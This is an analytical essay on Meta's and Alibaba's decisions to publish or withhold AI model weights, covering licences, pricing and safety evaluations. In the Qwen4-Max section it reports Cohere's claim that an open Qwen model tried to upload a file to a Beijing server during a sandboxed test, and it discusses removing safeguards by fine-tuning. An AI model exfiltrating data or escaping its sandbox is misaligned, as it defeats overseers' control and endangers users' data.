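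This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model but a weaker reason to publish it, since a closed Llama would also have protected Meta from OpenAI's terms of service. To justify publishing, Zuckerberg also needed to claim that a model used only by Meta would fall behind one that a whole industry was building tools for. That may be right. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90 per cent of the open models then in use were based on Llama, so Meta came close to setting a standard, at least for a while.

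Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg also wanted to weaken potential monopolists. If good models are free, nobody can control all access to AI or charge much for it. Databricks offered Llama to its customers and stood to gain from free models, but Wendell's reading fits what Zuckerberg had said about Apple.

Outsiders disagreed about whether giving Llama away made sense for Meta. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, called Meta's reasons "the big puzzle" and found the policy hard to justify on economic grounds alone. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called it "a stroke of genius" and said that Meta would have taken much longer to catch up without outside developers. She may be giving those developers too much credit, because Meta was also planning to spend as much as $40 billion on capital projects in 2024,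 much of it on AI, which would have helped it catch up with or without them.

The private arguments that Goldman describes largely match what Zuckerberg told investors. In both, people expected faster improvement and lower costs, and the hard question was how Meta would make money. The main difference is that LeCun and Pineau wanted an open release partly because Meta was behind, while Zuckerberg publicly talked about the advantages of being "the open source leader". Catching up is a more temporary motive than leading, because a company that has caught up may no longer want to help everyone else.

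### "Anyway"

Zuckerberg also argued that withholding weights would achieve little. In February 2024 he told investors that other open-source models would be available "anyway". In the July letter he wrote that closed models could still be stolen, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to prevent the theft. If American companies kept their models closed, he expected the leading models to end up with a few big companies and hostile governments, while start-ups and universities went without.

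Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would fit on a large thumb drive, as Zuckerberg suggested. But a file's size has little to do with how hard it is to steal. A spy has to get into the developer's systems and copy the weights out without anyone stopping the transfer, and the developer can make both harder. It would also be odd for a company to treat its own poor security as something it can't change.

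Even if Zuckerberg was right that foreign spies could steal any model they wanted, the stolen copy would go to a government, which would have good reasons not to share it with the public. His argument depends on this, because he says that start-ups and universities would miss out if companies stayed closed. So the argument, if it works, gives companies a reason to choose openness but doesn't show that they lack a choice.

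It also assumes that the hostile government gains little from publication because it would have had the weights already. That assumption is least convincing for smaller groups and for parts of a government that have no spies inside Meta. According to Goldman, Reuters reported in November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, which required no theft.

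The claim about other open models is more serious. If a rival was about to publish an equally good model, Meta gave up little by going first, but its release also made little difference. Zuckerberg wanted investors to believe that Meta was giving away no great advantage, and developers to believe that Llama was special. These aims are in some tension.

The tension is visible in Zuckerberg's interview with Patel, eleven weeks after the February call. He said other companies had built new models from the design of the largest Llama 2, but there was nothing open like the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. He called the improvement "a big step function". If he was right, Meta was publishing models in 2024 that the public could not have got elsewhere, and some of the other open models existed only because Meta had published the previous generation. He might still have been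 right that others would catch up. By January 2025 investors were panicking over DeepSeek, which also published its weights. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg telling them it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" about what DeepSeek meant for Meta.

### When Meta would stop

Zuckerberg told Patel that he was inclined towards open source but had not committed to releasing every model. He said Meta would not release a model if it became capable of something qualitatively different and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

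Patel asked what such a capability might be. Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract, because almost any product can behave badly and what matters is whether the company can mitigate the harm. Patel replied that mitigation doesn't work well for open weights, since anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away, and asked what Meta would do about a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg conceded the point about fine-tuning and suggested leaving some kinds of knowledge out of the training. He also argued that people with good AI could defend themselves against people with bad intentions. When Patel asked whether that was true of biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he didn't know that it was.

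The condition was real but very loose, because it rested on Meta's own judgement at each release and Meta had no written threshold in April 2024. Zuckerberg accepted that it was "a fair point" to want one for the most extreme risks, though he thought that fraud and violence deserved more attention for the next generation or two of models. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later funded AI safety work, wanted a firmer limit. He told Goldman that he didn't oppose open models but thought it inappropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful ones.

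Zuckerberg was clearer about the commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would publish a model that had cost $10 billion to develop and had passed every safety test. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He said Meta published infrastructure, such as its server designs, but not products, such as the code for Instagram. Llama counted as infrastructure because Meta still had to do a lot of work to turn it into something people would use. If the model became more of the product, publishing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be driving down the price of its own goods. He did not think Meta had reached that point.

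This condition is better evidence about whether Meta chose openness than anything in the letter. Zuckerberg described a policy that depended on Meta's interests, and he named the change that might reverse it. He also noted that many investors assumed openness was temporary and that Meta would later make its models proprietary. He thought they failed to see how open technology could create many winners. But by his own reasoning, the investors could be right without anyone at Meta changing their principles, if a better assistant needed less work around the model or if Meta decided to sell access to the model.

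Zuckerberg was still optimistic in January 2025, saying that this could well be the year when Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used AI models, according to Constellation Research. Meta released Llama 4 in April. At the end of July, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). He cited the risk from superintelligence, not the economics.

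## Meta's closed Muse Spark and its partial return to open weights

In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, but he named no model and gave no criteria for deciding. About two weeks earlier, The New York Times had reported that senior members of Meta's new AI division had discussed setting aside Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and building a closed model instead, but it did not report a decision.

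Meta was already holding back its largest model in April 2025. It published the two smaller Llama 4 models that month but only previewed Behemoth, which it called "our most powerful yet to serve as a teacher for our new models", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta could distil Behemoth into smaller models without releasing Behemoth's weights.

Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the training-data company Scale AI, led the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division took about nine months to produce its first model.

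### A model nobody could download

Meta introduced that model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and did not publish its weights. People could use it in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its Ray-Ban glasses within weeks. Meta offered outside developers only a private API preview, limited to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

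Meta also said less about Muse Spark than it had about Llama. It had published a parameter count for each Llama model it released, but according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, Meta had provided no parameter count, weights or open licence for Muse Spark by 10 July.

On 9 July Meta opened a public API for Muse Spark 1.1, charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) described this as the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August, along with a coding agent called Muse Code (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Five days later it began publishing weights again.

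| Model | Date in 2026 | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta's own apps, and a private API preview |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Paid public API |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

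### Why Meta closed it

Meta gave safety as its reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Wang said the model had triggered safety checks on biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control, according to BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary of an interview. (Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways that the people responsible for it can't correct or stop.) He said future decisions about opening models would depend on whether the models passed rigorous security evaluations.

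Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026) is consistent with this. It concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI". Filters on requests and answers protect only a model that runs on Meta's servers, so a model could be acceptable in Meta's app but too dangerous to release as open weights.

Safety doesn't explain everything Meta did in April, though. Meta could have kept the same kinds of filters on a public API, but it didn't offer one for another three months, perhaps because the service wasn't ready.

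Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on launch day to include new open-source models in the Muse family.

Outsiders suggested other reasons for the closure. Ars Technica called it a clean break from Llama, which had done only moderately well with users and on independent rankings. That weak reception explains why Meta would start again with a new model, but it only partly explains why Meta kept the new model closed, since Meta could have published Muse Spark and hoped for a better response. Still, if few outsiders wanted to build on Llama 4, Meta would have gained less from their improvements, which Zuckerberg had relied on heavily in defending the Llama releases.

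AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* attributed the closure to money. Meta expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital investments in 2026, and the article called the pressure to earn something from them "existential", which seems too strong. At $4.25 per million output tokens, and ignoring the smaller charge for input, Meta would have to sell about 235 trillion tokens to take in $1 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of the year's planned investment, before subtracting the cost of running the model.

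Meta's API pricing also suggested that it was in no hurry to recover its costs. Zuckerberg put the price at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* noted that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on subscriptions and API margins. AlgeriaTech expected most of the return to come from advertising and commerce in Meta's apps. A company that earns its money that way loses few sales by publishing weights.

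A more modest commercial explanation is that Muse Spark had become more of a product. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that this would make publishing the weights a harder economic decision. Meta started selling access to its model in 2026. It was also building its assistant around Muse Spark, and a rival could have used the weights in a competing assistant. This explanation fits what Meta did, but neither Wang nor Zuckerberg seems to have given it as the reason.

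### The August essay

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it distilled from Muse Spark and that can run on a laptop. Its licence is Apache 2.0, according to a copy of Meta's model card on the Hugging Face page for *Optime 30B*, a third-party model derived from Muse Glimmer. Unlike Llama's licence, Apache 2.0 does not require the largest companies to ask for permission to use the model.

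Meta was more cautious about the larger model. It said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, but did not do so that day.

Zuckerberg explained the new commitment in a 6,500-word essay. According to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed its own open models to compete with Chinese ones. He opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models. He wanted Washington to remove the hurdles he believed put American developers at a disadvantage, including in training data.

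He returned to the first argument in September on Sources, the journalist Alex Heath's podcast. He said he was "much more worried about a small number of labs or people having control" of something so capable, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also said some labs were training more advanced models and not even releasing them. He named no company, but Heath's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI.

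The argument about concentrated power doesn't explain the timing. It was as strong in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, as in August. Zuckerberg had also made a version of it in 2024, before Meta closed any of its models. He may have believed it throughout but given it less weight in April than the safety checks or Meta's business interests.

Competition with China fits the timing better. Chinese open models had been getting closer to the best American ones, and by late July Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3. But Zuckerberg had already made the same argument in The Wall Street Journal in July, so his position probably changed some time before the August essay. The order of events doesn't show that any particular Chinese release prompted it.

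It's also unclear whether publishing an American model helps America compete, since Chinese developers can download it too. The release could still help, depending on how many developers around the world build on Meta's model instead of a Chinese one. Zuckerberg seems to have had such adoption in mind when he wrote that American open models should be the best globally.

Nolan suggested several possible motives that Zuckerberg did not state, but cited nobody inside Meta. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a return to open weights might restore some momentum and reassure investors. It would also set Meta apart from its closed rivals and give it a political argument for public and government support. The political motive has the most support in Zuckerberg's essay, because he also used it to ask the government for help. A company that wants easier access to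 training data has a better case if it can say that everyone will get the resulting model.

### What Meta published in October

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger release on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It is about twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, previously the largest model Meta had published. It can take in up to a million tokens of text, images and audio at once.

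Meta advertised it as a model people could run at home, on two Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 1,630 gigabytes, which is too much for the pair, but compressed to 8 bits it takes up 816 gigabytes and fits. Few households own two computers like that, but many companies and universities could buy them.

The published model differs slightly from the one Meta had been serving. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's own PyTorch team, explains that Meta started from the August version and gave it additional safety post-training, meaning further training after the main run to change how the model behaves. Meta wanted to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without the protective systems on Meta's servers.

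This should help against someone who types in a dangerous request, but much less against someone who fine-tunes the model, as Zuckerberg had conceded to Patel two years earlier. On the day of the release, Meta also provided software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open. Legitimate developers need this software, but it would be equally useful for removing the safety training. The model's size is probably a greater obstacle, because fine-tuning 816 billion parameters normally takes far more hardware than running them. But one well-equipped group could do the work and share the result with everyone else.

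Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon, but people will already have copies of the weights when that report comes out.

The April and October decisions are slightly hard to reconcile. According to Wang, the first Muse Spark triggered safety checks that kept it closed, yet six months later Meta published a version that was better at coding. The additional safety training may have made the difference. Meta may also have changed its criteria. Its April report referred to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and its October announcement used another name, although a new name doesn't prove that the thresholds changed.

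There is some reason to be cautious about the evaluation result, because Meta announced its plan to publish version 1.2 more than nine weeks before it announced that the open version had passed. Meta could still have cancelled the release with some embarrassment, but the people running the evaluation presumably knew which result the company hoped for.

Meta's API customers could use version 1.2 for about ten weeks before anyone could download it. By October Meta had also built version 1.3, which has the same base model as Muse Spark Open, meaning that both started from the same main training run. The open weights were therefore not badly out of date, and a developer with enough money and skill could try to reproduce some of the later improvements.

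Meta kept its newest models closed, however. Three days before the release, it had unveiled Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Keeping them closed is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's worry about a few companies controlling something so capable. He could answer that Meta lets many people use its closed models, whereas the laboratories he criticised were keeping their best ones to themselves. But people who use Wonder through Meta's services depend on Meta to keep providing it. Wide access spreads the model's benefits, but Meta keeps the control that Zuckerberg had described in September as the danger.

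### Who has to pay

Meta described the new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The main limit applies to companies that sell access to the model. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it offers the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software without paying. Their products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

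Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives the same threshold and adds that affiliated companies count together, which would stop a large company from avoiding the rule by hosting the model through a small subsidiary. The article also says developers may distil the model into smaller ones.

A start-up with $30 million in revenue that rents out access to open models would need Meta's agreement before offering Muse Spark Open, while a bank with $30 billion in revenue could run the model for its own staff without an agreement. The rule is less clear for companies that build the model into software they sell. Riley says they can do this for free, but Financial Express reports that the rule also covers selling "derivative outputs" through an API. A software company whose product has its own API may therefore need legal advice.

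The rule suits Zuckerberg's stated aim of sharing in resellers' revenue better than Llama's limit on monthly users did, because it applies to the business of selling access. Its threshold is also low enough to cover fairly small hosts, which were free to resell Llama.

It also reduces a cost of publishing the weights. Meta now sells API access itself, and fees from hosting companies can make up for some of the sales it loses.

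How much Meta collects isn't public. The day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five outside hosts, all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, the same prices Meta had charged for version 1.1 in July. Hosts competing freely would probably undercut one another before long. The identical prices might mean that payments to Meta left the hosts little room to charge less, or only that nobody had changed the obvious starting price on the first day. Prices were also similar across hosts for Kimi K3, whose licence also requires some companies to make a separate agreement. Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering it in July, most of them at or near Moonshot's own price.

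Meta can enforce a rule like this fairly easily against hosting companies, because they advertise what they sell. It has much less power over private users. The Chinese army's reported work with an early Llama model suggests that a ban on military use would achieve little against a foreign government.

### What people could still download

People who already used Llama or had built products on it could keep using it after Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models in August 2026. However, the Llama models were getting old. Muse Glimmer came about 16 months after Llama 4, and Muse Spark Open about 18 months after.

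Other developers continued to release open-weight models in the meantime. OpenAI and Google had open-weight families by the summer of 2026, although Scientific American noted that they kept their most capable systems for paying customers or their own services. Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, released an open model called Inkling in July. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) were among the leading publishers of open-weight models worldwide.

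Meta's own test results give a rough idea of what the public was missing. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. If these results hold up, people who wanted an American open model gained a great deal in October, and more than those who were happy to use a Chinese one, since several Chinese models beat Meta's at coding. Meta chose the tests and the rivals in its table, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

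### What the two reversals show

Meta withheld the weights of its new flagship in April, said in August that it would publish those of a later version, and did so in October. It could have published the flagship's weights in April, since it had released very large models before. It could also have kept selling access to version 1.2 after August without releasing the weights.

Meta may well have followed a single policy all along. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would be selective about which models it opened, and in April 2026 he promised that some Muse models would be open. On this reading, Meta never reversed itself but waited until it had a model it was willing to publish. The releases still look just as much like choices, because a company that decides model by model exercises more control over what spreads than one that publishes everything out of habit.

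A company's freedom to close its models can depend on the customers its earlier open models brought in. This seems less true of Meta than of a start-up, because Meta's own apps already had an enormous audience for Muse Spark. AlgeriaTech reported that the Meta AI app rose to fifth place on the App Store after the launch. But the closed period was too short to show how Meta would have fared if it had kept its weights private for several years while Chinese companies gave theirs away. If Nolan is right that Meta wanted to regain momentum, its managers may have begun to feel pressure from this competition after only four months.

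But being behind did not determine whether Meta published its models. In 2023 LeCun and Pineau thought Meta should publish Llama 2 partly because it was behind its rivals. Meta was behind again in April 2026, after Llama 4 disappointed, but this time it kept its new model closed. It still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in August, when it promised to publish.

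## Alibaba's Qwen: which models it opens and which it keeps

Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that Meta had different incentives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon because it didn't sell cloud computing. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, does sell it and has about 36 per cent of China's cloud market, more than any other company. It has also published the weights of many models in its Qwen series. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek.

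Alibaba usually publishes the weights of its smaller models but keeps its largest ones closed and sells access to them. It has changed the size cutoff several times.

### The record since 2023

In a name such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, "397B" means the model has 397 billion parameters in total, and "A17B" means it uses 17 billion of them for each token. Alibaba uses "Max" for the top models in the range.

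| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Open |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters | Open |
| 28 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| 28 April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 1 trillion parameters | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
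| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Open, Alibaba's own licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open, Apache 2.0 |

It wasn't always obvious which model was Alibaba's flagship. The company called Qwen3-235B-A22B its flagship when it published the weights in April 2025 (The Decoder, *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors*), although it had been selling the closed Qwen2.5-Max for three months. In September 2025 it again had a larger closed model, Qwen3-Max, which developers could reach through Alibaba Cloud's API using sample code in Qwen (2025).

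Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a free download about five months after Qwen3-Max. The Qwen team said the new model performed at a comparable level and handled long inputs 19 times faster, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. If Alibaba's own comparison is fair, the company had a head start with its closed model and then gave away an equivalent that was much cheaper to run.

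Alibaba became more restrictive in the spring. Product Hunt's *Qwen3* page lists four Qwen3.6 models for April 2026, two of them closed. The largest open one had 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the model Alibaba had published in February. The drop in size overstates the loss to downloaders, because the small open models had become much better, but Alibaba was now withholding two tiers of its range.

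Alibaba opened its top tier once, with Qwen3.8-Max. It launched the model at the beginning of August and said that the weights would follow the next week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It released them as promised under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the Qwen team's model card on Hugging Face notes that this was the first Max-class model the team had opened.

The downloadable model lacked some features of the version Alibaba sold through its API, though. It handled only text, while the API version also accepted images and video. It always reasoned at length before answering, which API customers could switch off. By default, it took in about 262,000 tokens, which users could extend, compared with a million in the API. These differences gave even a well-equipped user some reason to pay for the API.

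### How a free model brings in money

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, spoke to students at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025. When his interviewer asked how Alibaba made money by being so generous, he answered, "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer." He meant the models themselves. Alibaba also hosts models, running them on its own chips, and Tsai compared a hosted model to a hotel, where guests rent a room they did not have to build and pay extra for services.

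A software company that wants to use Qwen3.8 can send its requests to Alibaba's API, which in August charged customers outside China $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. It can also download the weights and run them on processors rented from Alibaba Cloud, in which case it pays Alibaba for the processors but not for the model. Either way, it may also buy storage and other cloud services from Alibaba.

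The company might instead run Qwen3.8-27B on its own machines or on Amazon's. Alibaba earns nothing from that use, because Apache 2.0 requires no payment. It could still benefit indirectly, such as if the company later moves to a larger Qwen model on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba encourages this move in the model card, where it recommends the API to anyone who wants easy integration and provides sample code that works with either a self-hosted model or Qwen Cloud after a few small changes.

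Alibaba tried to collect more from its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max. The model's licence resembles the MIT licence, with exceptions for big companies, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model or use it in an AI work assistant also need a separate licence if their total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Vercel, which offers developers access to the model, tells them that large providers must get this licence from Alibaba Cloud.

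A rule about hosts makes more sense for the large model than for the small one. Even at 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-Max takes up about 1,200 gigabytes, more memory than the two Mac Studios that Meta recommended for Muse Spark Open have, so most people will use it through a hosting service. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop, so most of its users would never use a hosting service. On one check, the Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-Max showed only 978 downloads in the previous month, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people used it, because a host can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

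Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) called the new licence "a platform play, not a gift". It does seem to be a platform play, but small hosts and companies running the model for themselves still got it for free. Meta adopted a similar rule two months later, with a lower threshold of $20 million.

It is harder to say how well the free models bring in cloud customers. By August Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, but neither number shows how many users became paying customers. Alibaba (2026) reported that cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64 per cent in the September quarter from a year earlier. According to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), chief executive Eddie Wu told investors on 19 November that AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan that quarter, or 49 per cent of recurring cloud revenue from outside customers.

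In his prepared remarks, Wu credited demand for computing, storage, model access and AI applications, and did not mention open weights. Part of the demand also came from AI laboratories that rented Alibaba's computers to train and run their own models, and those customers might have come without Qwen. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) points out that the accounts do not show what each model earned. Tsai's explanation is plausible and fits the way Alibaba presents its models to developers, but confirming it would require the share of new cloud revenue from customers who started with a free model, which Alibaba has not published.

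Alibaba also had less to lose by publishing its models than US developers of closed models, which have reportedly earned margins of 40 to 50 per cent. Alibaba's cloud margin was in single digits earlier in 2026, and it had more to gain than they did if free models helped to fill its data centres.

### Lin Junyang's departure

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a strong advocate of open source, left Alibaba in March 2026. Within weeks, Alibaba released the closed Qwen3.6 models, and observers began to speculate that the company was giving up open models to make more money. In May, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described a shift from open to closed models after turnover in the team's leadership, and noted that Alibaba had also started charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool. It took these changes as a sign that Alibaba now valued revenue from its best models more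 than reach.

Several analysts disagreed that Alibaba had to choose between open and closed models. Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business strategies at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that models were only one layer of a larger product and that most AI companies combined open and closed parts.

Alibaba's earlier releases support the analysts up to a point. It kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was still there, so his departure can't have started the policy of selling the best model, though it may have allowed the policy to spread to the next tier down. New leadership with more interest in revenue could explain the large change between February and April. But the dates fit equally well with Alibaba having planned the change before Lin left, and he might even have left because of it.

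In August, five months after Lin left, Alibaba published the weights of a Max model, having kept every earlier one closed. That makes it hard to believe that Lin had been the main obstacle to paid models. He may have mattered a good deal to the Qwen team, but the company was able to open models or keep them closed without him.

### Why Qwen4-Max stayed closed

Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and did not publish the weights. The API costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The model has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Alibaba promised smaller open models from the same series "soon" and published the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, 18 days later. A compressed version of it can run on a single graphics card, according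 to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*.

Alibaba does not appear to have explained why it withheld the larger model. Observers have suggested commercial, safety and regulatory reasons, and there was some support for each in the launch.

Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep some models closed. Selling access would help it recover some of its spending, and no other host can undercut it on a model that only Alibaba has. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reported that capital expenditure rose 60 per cent in the September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan, and that 34.5 billion yuan more cash left the company than came in. Its shares had fallen about 40 per cent during the year. Exame found that the division containing Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on the company's adjusted measure, three times as much as a year before,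 partly because of the cost of running the Qwen app.

If a customer spends $100,000 a year, Alibaba would keep $40,000 at a margin of 40 per cent, which is roughly what a successful closed developer earns. It would keep $14,500 at 14.5 per cent, its overall cloud margin in the September quarter. At the cloud margin, an open model would need nearly three times as many customers to earn as much. The comparison is rough because the margins cover different kinds of business. Alibaba also could not count on the higher margin, because it competes with Chinese developers whose models are free to download.

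The price of Qwen4-Max suggests that Alibaba did not get a higher margin simply by closing the model's weights. The closed Qwen3.7-Max cost $2.50 per million input tokens, the open Qwen3.8-Max $2 and the closed Qwen4-Max $1.50, and output prices fell in step. The last cut was 25 per cent. The number of parameters used for each token, a crude guide to running costs, also fell by 25 per cent. If closing the weights made Alibaba more money, it probably did so by sending more of the traffic to Alibaba's servers.

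Alibaba gave safety much more prominence in its statements about the launch. It had removed training data that could help the model attack computer systems, while keeping data useful for defence, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its own experts had reviewed the results. In October, before the launch, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

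But Alibaba described these as precautions built into the model, and none of them requires keeping the weights closed. Filtering the training data is most useful when a developer plans to publish the model, because someone who downloads it can remove its refusals much more easily than they can add knowledge that was left out of its training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg that such filtering was a good but imperfect way to make open models harder to misuse. Zhipu (Z.ai) carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 in the summer and then published it.

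Alibaba's own findings further weaken the safety explanation. Its internal evaluations found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would substantially help people with dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Outsiders have not confirmed this, and Alibaba may privately have been less sure. The same article cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models. Still, if Alibaba had withheld its flagship for safety, it would have had good reason to say so in November 2026, when people were worried about AI-enabled attacks and the company was already advertising its precautions.

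The regulatory explanation depends mostly on timing. Ding and Anderson discuss the closed launch alongside China's October draft export rules, which could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba may have preferred to wait for the final rules, because it could withdraw an API from foreign customers but could not recall published weights. A preliminary ranking by Arena.ai, which compares models by users' votes, put Qwen4-Max first among Chinese models, so the company had some reason to think the rules might apply. Yet TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* lists API prices for Singapore and Virginia, so Alibaba was not avoiding overseas deployment altogether. Nobody quoted in the coverage said officials had asked Alibaba to withhold the weights.

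The commercial explanation has the most support, largely because it also explains Alibaba's earlier decisions. Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed before anyone had seen the draft rules, so its return to that practice in November probably needs no new explanation. The draft may have made the decision easier or ruled out a second exception. If China drops the restriction and Alibaba still keeps its flagships closed, the regulatory explanation will look weaker.

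That makes the August decision the harder one to explain. Moonshot had just published Kimi K3, the strongest open model at the time, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days. Alibaba may have wanted to regain the attention that Moonshot and Z.ai had been getting, and the new licence let it do so without giving large hosts a free product. It has not said whether the licence earned any money, so outsiders can't tell whether it returned to closed weights because the experiment had failed.

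### Did anything force Alibaba to publish?

Alibaba could keep its best model closed, and for most of 2025 and 2026 it did. Competition did speed up its work. Tsai said that DeepSeek's R1 model so alarmed Alibaba's engineers in January 2025 that they cancelled their New Year holidays and slept at the office until they had a competitive model. Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* links his story to Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba released on 28 January as a closed model, even though DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

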